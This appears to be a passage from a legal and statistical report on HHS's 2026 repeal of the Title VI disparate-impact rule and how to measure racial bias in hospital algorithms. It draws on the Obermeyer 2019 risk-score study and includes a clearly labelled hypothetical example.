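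This shows that HHS was free to drop the effects test, but it is less clear that HHS had to. Agencies often write preventive rules that cover more than the conduct they want to stop because that conduct is hard to catch, and people tend to hide discrimination. Five Justices accepted that view of Title VI in 1983. The Justice Department replies that the effects rules are far too broad to count as preventive. No court had to settle this in July, because an agency may repeal even a lawful rule if it gives adequate reasons.

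HHS's constitutional reason is tied to its worry about racial balancing. On this view, a hospital that fears liability for a racial gap will close it by sorting patients by race, which the Constitution forbids governments to do and Title VI forbids recipients of federal funds to do. OCR director Paula Stannard said HHS would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic."

A hospital could respond that way, but the effects test did not require it to. In the nurse program, the gap comes from predicting cost when the aim is to find illness. The hospital can switch to a label closer to illness, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and apply one cut-off to everybody. This does not treat any patient differently because of race. The worry is stronger where nobody can find a better method and the hospital's lawyers still want the numbers to look even. The Justice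 Department's main example is a $5 million grant program from the 2022 fiscal year for legal help to crime victims in communities of listed racial groups. In that program an agency chose to target groups, so it is little evidence of what recipients do to avoid liability for effects.

HHS's argument about cost is the weakest. The Justice Department said that scarce data made the costs and benefits of its rule hard to quantify. It also argued that few recipients could have relied on the effects rules, because it had hardly enforced them. If so, the rules can't have put much pressure on many recipients either. The department could answer that fear of a lawsuit changes behavior even when lawsuits are rare. That is plausible for a hospital with cautious lawyers, but the department offered no measurements.

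The critics' favorite argument is historical. Rosenbaum, the health law scholar who sees two meanings of discrimination in the 1964 regulations, stresses that officials wrote them immediately after Congress passed the Act. Courts still give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted at the outset and kept for decades, as *Loper Bright* allows. But the history carries less weight here because the Supreme Court has already interpreted the statute, and a lower court could not adopt Rosenbaum's reading of "discrimination" without contradicting *Sandoval*.

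Rosenbaum's argument from the purpose of federal spending is stronger. She points out that Title VI came a year before the great expansion of federal social programs in 1965, and that those programs could succeed only if they served people of all races. Congress may attach conditions to its money that go beyond what the Constitution requires. Section 602 gives her some support, because it requires agencies' rules to be consistent with the objectives of the laws that provide the money, and Medicare's objective is to get care to older and disabled people. The usual reply is that Congress has to state its conditions clearly, so that recipients know what they are agreeing to, and the word "discrimination" does not clearly include unintended effects. But hospitals had been signing promises to obey the HHS regulations since the 1960s, and those regulations explicitly covered such effects.

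The critics' strongest argument is about proof. In the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions*, Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia argues that it is much easier to show what a policy does than what its makers intended, and warns that the use of artificial intelligence could worsen racial gaps in maternal health. The argument about proof applies especially well to algorithms, because the people who chose predicted cost as a label may not have thought about race at all. HHS answers that OCR will still look at statistics as evidence of intent, but in a case like this there may be no intent to prove. The Justice Department considered the point and accepted that repeal might "leave some problems unaddressed and others inadequately addressed."

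Critics also object that nobody outside the government had a chance to comment. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP), a legal advocacy group for low-income patients, raised this objection to the Justice Department's rule, and it applies equally to the HHS rule. Federal law normally requires agencies to take comments on new rules, but it exempts rules about grants, benefits and contracts. The Justice Department relied on that exemption and listed earlier uses of it, including a 1988 rule that widened a minority-business program at airports. HHS promised in 1971 to take comments on such rules anyway, but withdrew that policy in March 2025. The objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of how HHS made the decision than as a ground for overturning it. HHS might at least have learned from hospitals' comments whether the effects rule had led anyone to sort patients by race.

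No one appears to have sued over the HHS rule as of early December 2026. Even if a court struck down the rule and restored the old text, OCR could decline to enforce it, and under *Sandoval* patients could not enforce it themselves.

### Conduct before July 24, 2026

Hospitals were already using many of their current scores when the effects provision was in force. If a score had an unjustified racial effect in 2025, the hospital was breaking the HHS rules at the time, and the repeal did not make that conduct lawful retroactively. But the repeal left almost nobody able or willing to act on the violation. Patients could not sue over effects before July and still cannot. OCR's main remedy is to make a recipient comply or lose its funding, and a hospital cannot be out of compliance with a provision that no longer exists. The executive order also makes OCR very unlikely to look for another remedy.

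The older conduct can still matter in other ways. If a hospital learned of a racial gap in 2025 and kept the score without a good reason, OCR or a private plaintiff might use that as evidence of intent. A hospital that signed an agreement with OCR to fix a score remains bound until the agreement expires or OCR releases it, and the order gives OCR a reason to do so. The decision-tool rule's duty to check has applied since May 2025, so a hospital that did no checking that year may have broken that rule regardless of any change to the Title VI regulations.

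Hospitals may also get mixed signals about whether to look for racial gaps. In July 2025 the Attorney General advised recipients to evaluate the racial impact of criteria that look neutral, and the law firm Pillsbury sees tension between that advice and the repeal (*US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*). The two are easier to reconcile if the advice is about intent, since a criterion that looks neutral can be a deliberate stand-in for race. Either way, a hospital that measures the effects of its scores is following the government's advice. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) urges recipients to keep monitoring their programs, because plaintiffs can still use a disparity in an intentional discrimination case.

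### Whether a later administration could restore the old rule

A later administration could restore the effects provision in much the same way this one removed it. The president would revoke Executive Order 14281, HHS would write a new rule, and the Attorney General would approve it. HHS could use the same exemption to skip public comment, though it would be wise to take comments if it wanted the rule to survive in court. Dorsey & Whitney expects the Justice Department's changes to last at least some time beyond the current presidential term, and the HHS rule should last about as long.

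Defending a restored rule would be harder, because a hospital facing enforcement would ask the courts to decide whether Title VI allows such a rule at all, a question *Sandoval* left open. The tension that the Court noted in 2001 and the decision in *Loper Bright* both favor the hospital. By repealing the provision, HHS has put off that ruling, so a future HHS would have a weak case but no Supreme Court decision against it. A restored rule would also apply only to later conduct, because hospitals must be able to know the conditions on federal money when they accept it.

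Congress could avoid the problem by writing an effects test into Title VI. In May 2025, Representative Scott reintroduced the Equity and Inclusion Enforcement Act, which would let students and parents sue over disparate impact. As his committee describes it, the bill is about schools and would not help hospital patients.

### What the repeal did to Section 1557

The July rule did not change Section 1557's own regulations, and OCR still enforces them for race, as HHS (2026) did in the Duke case. That does not necessarily mean the effects test survives under Section 1557.

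The Section 1557 rule probably no longer includes an effects test for race. Its general provision is 45 CFR 92.101. Paragraph (a), in the February 2026 text on CustomsMobile, bans discrimination in health programs without defining it in terms of intent or effects. Paragraph (b), which HHS wrote in 2024, borrows the details from the department's other civil rights regulations. A recipient must comply with the specific prohibitions in the Title VI rules for race, and with those in the disability, sex and age rules for the other grounds. In 2024 the Title VI prohibitions included the effects provision. HHS has now deleted it, and the most natural reading is that paragraph (b) borrows the Title VI rules as they stand today.

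A complainant could still rely on paragraph (a). Paragraph (b) provides that its list of specific prohibitions does not limit the general ban, and Rosenbaum argues that Congress modeled Section 1557 on civil rights laws that already covered discriminatory effects. But Section 1557 bans discrimination on the grounds "prohibited under" Title VI and the other statutes, so a court would have to explain why race discrimination means more in Section 1557 than in Title VI itself. OCR will not make the paragraph (a) argument under the present executive order. A private plaintiff could, but would probably lose.

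### Disability, age and state law

Discriminatory effects still matter a good deal in disability cases. HHS's rules under Section 504, the disability law from the Baylor case, contain nearly the same language as the old Title VI provision. The standard wording bars "criteria or methods of administration" that have the effect of discriminating on the basis of "handicap." This quotation comes from one federal regulation, as reproduced by the legal database Casemine.

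In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court assumed that Section 504 covers some unintended effects, and asked whether a Tennessee limit on hospital days denied disabled Medicaid patients meaningful access to the benefit. The state had cut the number of days that Medicaid would pay for from 20 a year to 14. Among Medicaid patients who went to a hospital, 27.4 percent of disabled people had needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8 percent of others. The Court decided that disabled patients still had meaningful access because everyone got the same 14 days.

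A triage score could fare worse under that standard. A patient with long-standing kidney disease has extra SOFA points even before catching pneumonia. If those points put the patient last in line for a ventilator, they may have cut off access to the treatment altogether. The hospital would answer that the points do predict survival.

It is uncertain whether such a patient could sue, as opposed to complaining to OCR. CHLPI (2025), a health law center at Harvard, describes a case in which people with HIV objected under Sections 504 and 1557 that their drug benefits kept them from talking to a pharmacist in person and risked their privacy. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the laws allow disparate-impact claims, but dismissed the case without deciding. According to the National Women's Law Center's *NWLC on Trump-Vance Administration's Final HHS Rule Weakening Disability Nondiscrimination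 Protections* (2026), HHS issued a final rule in November 2026 that narrows disability protection for people with gender dysphoria, which is a different subject from the effects provision.

Hospitals have more latitude under age discrimination law. The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 and its regulations let a recipient use a reasonable factor other than age even if the factor affects age groups differently. Another agency's rule, reproduced in Chan Robles' *Standards for Determining Discriminatory Practices*, requires the factor to have a "direct and substantial relationship" to the program's normal operation or to a goal set by statute. HHS's wording is the same in substance. A ventilator plan that favors patients with better odds of survival will tend to favor the young, but those odds bear directly on the purpose of a ventilator. Predicted cost would be harder to defend if it led a hospital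 to pass over older patients who needed a nurse.

The executive order covers every statute and regulation, so it applies to all of these rules to the extent that they impose liability for effects. OCR can still bring disability cases based on effects, but it has instructions to give them low priority. Routes that do not depend on OCR therefore matter more than they used to. They include the Hill-Burton rule, under which a complainant may eventually go to court, and state law. *The End of Disparate Impact*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, points out that state civil rights laws still apply and that many keep a disparate-impact standard.

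The table shows the legal position in December 2026. "Effects alone" means a harmful disparity without proof of intent. In every row where effects alone can be enough, the hospital may still be able to justify its method.

| Legal route | Are effects alone enough? | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VI statute | No. It bans only intentional discrimination, though a disparity can be evidence. | OCR, the Justice Department and private plaintiffs | In force |
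| HHS Title VI rules (45 CFR part 80) | Not since July 24, 2026 | OCR and the Justice Department; private plaintiffs must sue under the statute | In force without the effects provision |
| General Section 1557 rule (45 CFR 92.101) | For race, probably not, because it borrows its specific prohibitions from the Title VI rules. For disability and age, see below. | OCR and the Justice Department; private plaintiffs can sue under the statute for intentional discrimination | In force, apart from the gender-identity provisions that a court struck down |
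| Decision-tool rule (45 CFR 92.210) | A disparity is neither enough nor necessary to break the duty to check. What counts is whether the hospital made reasonable efforts. | OCR. A private suit over the duty to check would face the *Sandoval* problem, since the duty goes further than the statute. | In force |
| Hill-Burton community service rule (42 CFR 124.603) | Yes, for admission policies in facilities that the program paid for | HHS and the Attorney General; a complainant can sue if HHS dismisses the complaint or the Attorney General does not sue within six months | In force in August 2026, with no reported change since; low priority for HHS under the executive order |
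| Disability: Section 504 and its HHS rules | Sometimes, especially if they deny meaningful access | OCR and the Justice Department; private suits over effects are unsettled | In force; low priority where a case rests on effects |
| Age Discrimination Act and its HHS rules | Sometimes, but not if the hospital used a reasonable factor other than age | OCR; individuals can seek a court order after first complaining to the agency | In force; low priority where a case rests on effects |
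| State civil rights law | In many states, yes | State agencies and, in some states, individuals | The federal repeal does not affect it |

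## Measuring whether an algorithm disadvantages a racial group

Until July 24, 2026, OCR first had to establish a racial gap when it used the Title VI effects rule against a hospital. A gap can still be evidence of intent, and a hospital subject to the decision-tool rule or a state disparate-impact law has other reasons to look for one.

The most detailed federal instructions are in the Justice Department's *Title VI Legal Manual*, which the department wrote for agency investigators when the effects rules were in force. An investigator had to identify a specific practice and show that it harmed people, that the harm fell disproportionately on a racial group, and that the practice caused the disparity. The department warns that it cannot guarantee that all of the manual is current, and the chapter on disparate impact no longer describes the law that OCR applies to hospitals. The chapter's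 advice on measurement is still useful because the calculations are the same regardless of what they are used to prove.

### The practice, the population and the harm

An assessor first has to identify the practice responsible for a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaska salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other employees were white. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the workers had not identified the hiring practice responsible. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, treats that requirement as an essential limit on employment cases, and the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* describes the same limit for disparate-impact claims generally. An assessor of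 a hospital algorithm would therefore need to state, for example, that the hospital ranks patients by predicted cost and offers places in its nurse program to the top 500, not only that most patients in the program are white.

A plaintiff can define the challenged practice too narrowly. In a 2011 case on rebuilding grants after hurricanes Katrina and Rita, a federal appeals court refused to consider one part of the grant formula alone, because other parts might have favored Black homeowners. If a patient objects to one input in a risk score, such as the number of specialist visits, a court could likewise refuse to consider that input alone.

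The practice being measured can also be defined too broadly. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for promotion to pass a written exam, which Black candidates failed at a much higher rate than white candidates. It then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that Black candidates as a whole did no worse than white ones. The Supreme Court still let those who had failed challenge the exam. *Teal* was an employment case, but courts have followed it under Title VI. A cut-off can end a patient's chances, much as the exam did for candidates, whereas an input only shifts the patient's score. A hospital that uses a strict cut-off should therefore measure its effect separately, even if doctors' referrals later even out the totals between racial groups.

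A failure to act can also be a practice. If a hospital sends invitations to its nurse program only in English, the assessor should count how many people in each language group reply.

The next choice is the population, which should be everyone exposed to the practice. For the nurse program, that means the patients the hospital scored, not everyone in the city or only the patients who enrolled. In a case about homeless shelters in New York, the court rejected the plaintiffs' figures because they counted only shelters in Brooklyn, while the city chose sites throughout the city. Likewise, if six hospitals in one system share a score and a cut-off, figures from one hospital may mislead.

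The scored population can leave people out. If the hospital scores only patients who had an appointment in the past year, anyone who could not get an appointment is missing from the comparison. The appointment rule is then a second practice, and measuring its effect requires a wider population, such as everyone registered with the hospital's clinics.

The assessor also has to choose which benefit or harm to count. In the nurse program, the benefit could be a high score, a phone call or enrollment, and it is best to record all three. For a scheduling model, the harm is a double-booked appointment. Courts have usually assumed that denying someone a service is harmful enough to count.

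The assessor should compare rates, because counts can hide a gap. In the manual's example, a school sent late students to the principal's office. It made 100 referrals of Asian American students and 100 of other students, which looks even. But it had only 124 Asian American students and 635 others, so the referral rates were 81 percent and 16 percent. The lateness policy was neutral, but it caused the gap because most of the Asian American students lived beyond a highway they could not cross on foot, and the first bus of the morning often arrived after classes had begun.

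### Everyone scored, or patients with equal need

A hospital can compare enrollment rates for all the Black and white patients it scored, or only for those who needed the program about equally. The choice often determines whether there appears to be a problem.

Two articles in Stoyanovich and Wood's course readings, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, define the terms computer scientists use for these comparisons. Demographic parity means that the algorithm selects the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity means that it selects the same share of the qualified people in each group, who here are the patients who need a nurse. Calibration means that, among patients with the same score, the average outcome is the same for each group. For example, if white patients with a score of 90 average $30,000 in spending, Black patients with that score should average about $30,000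 as well.

An algorithm generally cannot satisfy all of these criteria at once. When the outcome is more common in one group, an imperfect prediction cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates in the two groups. A vendor and a complainant may therefore both be right when the vendor shows that its score is calibrated and the complainant shows that it misses a larger share of sick Black patients than of other sick patients.

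Comparing everyone the algorithm scored requires no medical judgment and is hard for either side to manipulate. But it makes every difference look suspicious, including those caused by illness. If a hospital's white patients were on average 15 years older than its Black patients, it would probably enroll a larger share of white patients even with a perfect measure of need.

Comparing patients with equal need answers the objection that a racial gap reflects differences in illness, provided that the measure of need is sound. The measure must not depend on the quantity suspected of bias. A hospital that selects patients by predicted cost will find no gap in selection between Black and white patients with the same predicted cost. Controlling for last year's spending or type of insurance could hide much of the gap in the same way. The number of chronic conditions is a better measure, and laboratory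 results such as blood sugar may be better still.

Title VI sets no fixed rule about which comparison to use. An assessor should report both, because the first shows how the practice affects the whole patient population and the second tests the explanation a hospital is most likely to offer.

### Calculating the gap

The selection-rate ratio compares the share of one group that gets the benefit with the share of the other:

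Selection-rate ratio = pB ÷ pW

pB is the number of Black patients enrolled divided by the number scored, and pW is the same for white patients. A pB/pW ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.5 means Black patients get the benefit half as often as white patients.

The two-proportion z statistic tests whether a gap of that size could easily arise by chance:

z = (pW − pB) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/nW + 1/nB)]

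In the formula, p is the enrollment rate of both groups combined, and nW and nB are the numbers of white and Black patients scored. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how much the gap would vary if race had nothing to do with enrollment. A z of 2 means the gap is twice the standard error.

Statisticians usually call a gap significant when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about one time in 20 by chance alone. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the exclusion of Mexican Americans from grand juries, the Supreme Court mentioned "two or three standard deviations" as the point where chance becomes a doubtful explanation. Courts have often used that benchmark since.

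Suppose the hospital with the nurse program wins the grant for 200 more places. It now scores 8,000 white and 2,000 Black patients and enrolls the top 500, of whom 440 are white and 60 are Black. The enrollment rates are 5.5 percent for white patients and 3.0 percent for Black patients, and the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.55. The combined rate is 5 percent, which makes the standard error of the gap about 0.545 percentage points. The gap of 2.5 percentage points is therefore about 4.6 standard errors.

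The hospital enrolled 60 Black patients. If it had drawn 500 names at random from the 10,000, it would have picked about 100. In 95% of such draws, the number would have been between 83 and 117.

The assessor then looks only at patients with four or more chronic conditions. The hospital enrolled 320 of the 800 white patients in this group and 45 of the 300 Black patients. The table also includes the remaining patients.

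| Patients compared | White patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled | Selection-rate ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored | 440 of 8,000 (5.5%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 0.55 | 4.6 |
| Four or more chronic conditions | 320 of 800 (40%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 0.38 | 7.8 |
| Three or fewer | 120 of 7,200 (1.7%) | 15 of 1,700 (0.9%) | 0.53 | 2.4 |

The first row shows that the hospital's practice gives Black patients the benefit about half as often, and that chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. It doesn't establish whether the hospital passed over anyone who needed a nurse more than the people it enrolled.

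The second row is strong evidence of that. Among patients with at least four conditions, white patients were more than two and a half times as likely as Black patients to get a place. The hospital cannot argue that its Black patients are healthier, because 15 percent of them have four or more conditions, compared with 10 percent of white patients. The comparison of all scored patients therefore understated the disparity.

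The hospital could still object to the second row. "Four or more" covers patients with four mild conditions as well as patients with nine, so the white patients in the group might be sicker. The assessor can check by comparing patients with exactly four conditions, then five, then six, or by comparing blood pressure and blood sugar within the group. If the gap persists in these comparisons, the hospital's objection fails.

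Neither row shows what caused the gap or whether anyone intended it. The cause of a gap in human decisions can be hard to isolate, but a hospital can rerun an algorithm with the same 10,000 patients and 500 places, change only the label, and see how much of the gap disappears. It could then do the same with a single input or the cut-off. The results bear on causation and on whether the hospital had a better score available.

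"Chance" here means a process unrelated to race, since the algorithm is not random and the 10,000 patients are the whole population, not a sample. The z statistic shows only that such a process would hardly ever give this result. It cannot distinguish between deliberate bias, a badly chosen label and a real difference in health.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is a quick test from employment law. Federal agencies generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact if the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). For example, if white applicants have the highest hiring rate, at 50 percent, a rate below 40 percent for Black applicants would generally be evidence of adverse impact.

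The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted together in 1978. The agencies had been using two different sets of guidelines and wanted one position on hiring tests. The Supreme Court had already accepted disparate-impact liability in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The guidelines let agencies consider statistical significance and sample size as well as the ratio. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) extended the same analysis to hiring software, but cautioned that the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb.

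The employment rule is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they let agencies find liability from effects alone and so press employers to make decisions by race. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its hiring regulations on July 31. The National Law Review reported in the summer that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its part of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. The guidelines may no longer be in force when a reader cites them.

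People apply the four-fifths rule to algorithms because it is simple and they need a threshold, but it was never a test for hospital patients, and HHS did not write it into its Title VI rules. In the hypothetical case, both ratios, 0.55 and 0.38, are well below 0.8. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first ratio runs from about 0.42 to 0.71, so even its upper bound is below 0.8.

The rule works badly in several situations that are common in hospitals. Its result can depend on whether the assessor counts the patients who get a benefit or those who are denied it. The hospital turned away 94.5 percent of white patients and 97 percent of Black patients. Those rates differ by less than 3 percent, and a hospital could present them as nearly equal, even though the hospital accepted 5.5 percent of white patients and 3 percent of Black patients. When few patients get a benefit, the rate of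 getting it is more informative.

The rule also ignores the size of the groups. Suppose a small clinic enrolls 10 of 200 white patients and 1 of 40 Black patients. The ratio of 0.5 fails, but enrolling one more Black patient would have made the rates equal, and z is only about 0.7. If a large health system enrolls 4,000 of 10,000 white patients and 3,600 of 10,000 Black patients, the ratio of 0.9 passes, even though z is about 5.8 and the system enrolled 400 fewer Black patients.

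The worst flaw in comparing selection rates is that it ignores patients' need. The study that drew wide attention to bias in hospital algorithms examined a score that would have passed this test, because it selected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients.

### The study by Obermeyer and colleagues

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial risk score used at a large academic hospital. Companies in the industry estimated that they applied scores of this type to about 200 million Americans a year. Researchers outside a company can rarely see how such a product works, but this team had the score's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records.

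"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" drew on all primary care patients enrolled in certain insurance contracts between 2013 and 2015, and compared 6,079 who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. About 71 percent had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare. Their average age was 51.

The hospital used the score for a program much like the nurse program, with dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Software automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrollment and prompted the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider the program.

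The algorithm used insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" treats a risk score as unbiased if Black and white patients with the same score are, on average, equally healthy. The study measured health by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the score, where enrollment in a care management program became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

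Diagnoses depend partly on how often people see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol. The differences in blood pressure imply a 7.6 percent higher risk of death for Black patients, and the differences in blood sugar imply a 30 percent higher risk. These test results are the strongest evidence in the study because they don't depend on what an insurer paid.

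The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both groups, as its makers had intended, so the score looked fair when the researchers checked it against cost. Among patients in the top 5 percent by score, spending the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. In the middle of the score range, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995.

The bias arose because the algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Accurate cost predictions therefore ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. The researchers suggested several explanations, including transport, work and child care, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own attitudes, but did not determine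 how much each contributed.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated swapping the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients the hospital would enroll automatically rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. A hospital could not safely use this method to enroll patients, because it chooses them by race.

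The result also depends on which patients are compared. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those selected but only 11.9 percent of the sample, so the score selected about 4.5 percent of the Black patients and 2.8 percent of the white ones. The white rate is about 63 percent of the Black rate, so an investigator who applied the four-fifths rule to everyone scored would have concluded that the score disadvantaged white patients and closed the case. The score was biased against Black patients but still selected a larger share of them because they were so much sicker overall.

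#### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the other third. The models used the same kinds of inputs and again left out race, but each had a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows the results for the top 3 percent of patients by each model's score.

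| Label | Black share of the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Black patients made up nearly twice as large a share of the patients selected by the model that predicted chronic conditions as of those selected by the model that predicted total cost. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1 percent of spending, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs. A hospital using the chronic-conditions model would therefore be worse at finding expensive patients, but nearly as good at finding patients whose emergencies it might prevent.

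The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

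#### The regulators' letter and later research

On October 25, 2019, New York State's superintendent of financial services, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. They identified the company's product Impact Pro as the algorithm in the study. They told the company to show that the product was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, the Star Tribune reported in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not," according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

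The letter was the first step in an investigation and relied on a New York ban on insurers using discriminatory algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. The regulators used state law against a company that sold the score, and Title VI generally does not reach such companies. In July 2024 the same financial regulator told insurers to test the data and AI they use in underwriting and pricing, and to look for a less biased method if they find a disproportionate effect (Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*). That guidance does not cover how a hospital chooses patients.

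Later researchers have mostly refined the finding. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examined the choice of inputs in the same care program. Developers tend to add every input they have because more information usually improves a prediction, but an extra input can do harm when the label is a substitute for the real goal. Suppose patients who live far from the hospital are slightly sicker but spend less because the trip is hard. Adding distance would improve the prediction of cost but worsen the choice of patients. An assessor should therefore ask for the list of inputs as well as the label, even if race is not an input.

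*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses that the 2019 study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center. That is a fair caution about the exact numbers but a weaker objection to the conclusion, because the manufacturer found the same pattern in its national data and the study noted that cost was the usual label across the industry. The 2026 article also suggests why nobody noticed the pattern sooner. The data scientists may not have known how unequal access affects cost, compliance staff may not have known how to test for that effect, and doctors may have accepted low scores without questioning them.

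Audits with the inside access that the 2019 study had remain rare, and the public record for 2025 and 2026 contains little comparable work. Vendors still keep their formulas private, and hospitals seldom publish their own tests. That record is too thin to show whether a score bought this year has the problem found in 2019. The quickest check is to find out what outcome the algorithm was trained to predict, then compare the scores of patients of different races who have equal need.

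### How measurement goes wrong

#### Missing or guessed race

All the calculations so far require the hospital to know each patient's race. The best source is the patient's own answer, which Obermeyer and colleagues used. A front-desk clerk's guess is less reliable, and many records don't list race.

Dropping records with no race listed is risky because those patients may not be typical. People who rarely visit the hospital have had fewer chances to report their race, and they also have low predicted costs. A better approach is to calculate the range of possible results. Suppose the invented hospital had scored another 500 patients of unknown race and enrolled none of them. If all 500 were white, the white enrollment rate would fall to about 5.2 percent and the ratio would be 0.58. If all were Black, the Black rate would fall to 2.4 percent and the ratio would be 0.44. The conclusion would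 be the same in both cases. Had the ratio started at 0.85, the range might have been too wide to support a conclusion.

Some organizations estimate missing race data from surnames, addresses and census data. This works reasonably well for large groups but badly for individuals. Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the estimate for them depends heavily on the neighborhood. Errors usually make a disparity look smaller. For example, if one in five of the patients the hospital counted as Black were actually white, and the hospital had enrolled those patients at the usual white rate, the measured Black rate would be 3.5 percent instead of 3.0, and its ratio to the white rate would be 0.64 instead of 0.55. Estimation can also exaggerate a disparity, because a method that mainly identifies Black patients in segregated neighborhoods will miss those who live elsewhere and may have better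 access to care.

Collecting race data to measure a gap between racial groups is different from giving the algorithm race as an input. Hospitals should store the data where analysts can access it but the algorithm cannot.

#### Small groups

In a small group, a large disparity can arise by chance. Suppose the hospital also scored 60 Native American patients and enrolled one, for a ratio of 0.30 to the white rate. Even if these patients had the same chance of enrollment as white patients, the hospital would enroll one or none of them about one time in seven. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a disparity in a group enrolled at half the white rate, the hospital would need nearly 500 patients from that group.

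A result that is not significant does not show that the score is fair to a small group. To get larger numbers, the hospital can combine several years of data, pool its figures with those of other hospitals that use the same score and cut-off, or ask the vendor for national results. When the expected number of enrolled patients is below about five, the z formula is unreliable and an exact calculation, such as Fisher's test, is better. Merging small groups into an "other" category also gives larger numbers, but an advantage to one group can then hide a disadvantage to another.

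In very large groups, almost any difference is statistically significant, so an assessor should always report the number of patients affected alongside z.

#### Biased measures of the outcome

Testing an algorithm against the outcome it was trained to predict can't reveal that the outcome was the wrong one to use. The vendor in the 2019 study could have shown that its algorithm predicted cost equally accurately for Black and white patients at every score, and regulators who accepted cost as the outcome would have had no reason to object. Assessors should choose an outcome that matters to the patient, preferably one that does not depend on billing.

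Few outcome measures are perfect. A count of chronic conditions misses undiagnosed illnesses. In the invented case, some Black patients with four conditions may have only two on record. They would then be missing from the equal-need group, and the true gap could be larger than the table shows. Laboratory results avoid that problem only for people who have had the tests. Death is hard to misrecord, so it is a good check on triage scores. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an academic group that pointed to studies in which SOFA misjudged the risk of death by race.

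The program can also distort the evaluation of the score. If the nurses' care works, enrolled patients will have fewer emergencies, and a score that correctly rated them high risk will look wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind. A hospital can avoid much of this distortion by testing the score on records from before the program began.

It is also legally much safer to test a score on old data and change the method for everybody before the score affects any patient. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing that white candidates had done best, and the Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination under employment law. A hospital that drew up its list of 500, looked at the racial totals and then rearranged the list would invite a similar claim.

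#### Staff overrides

A program's results can differ from its algorithm's scores because people make decisions in between. In the 2019 study, 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the figure would have been 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have been 26.9 percent if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level. The doctors did very little to correct the algorithm, even though they had information about each patient.

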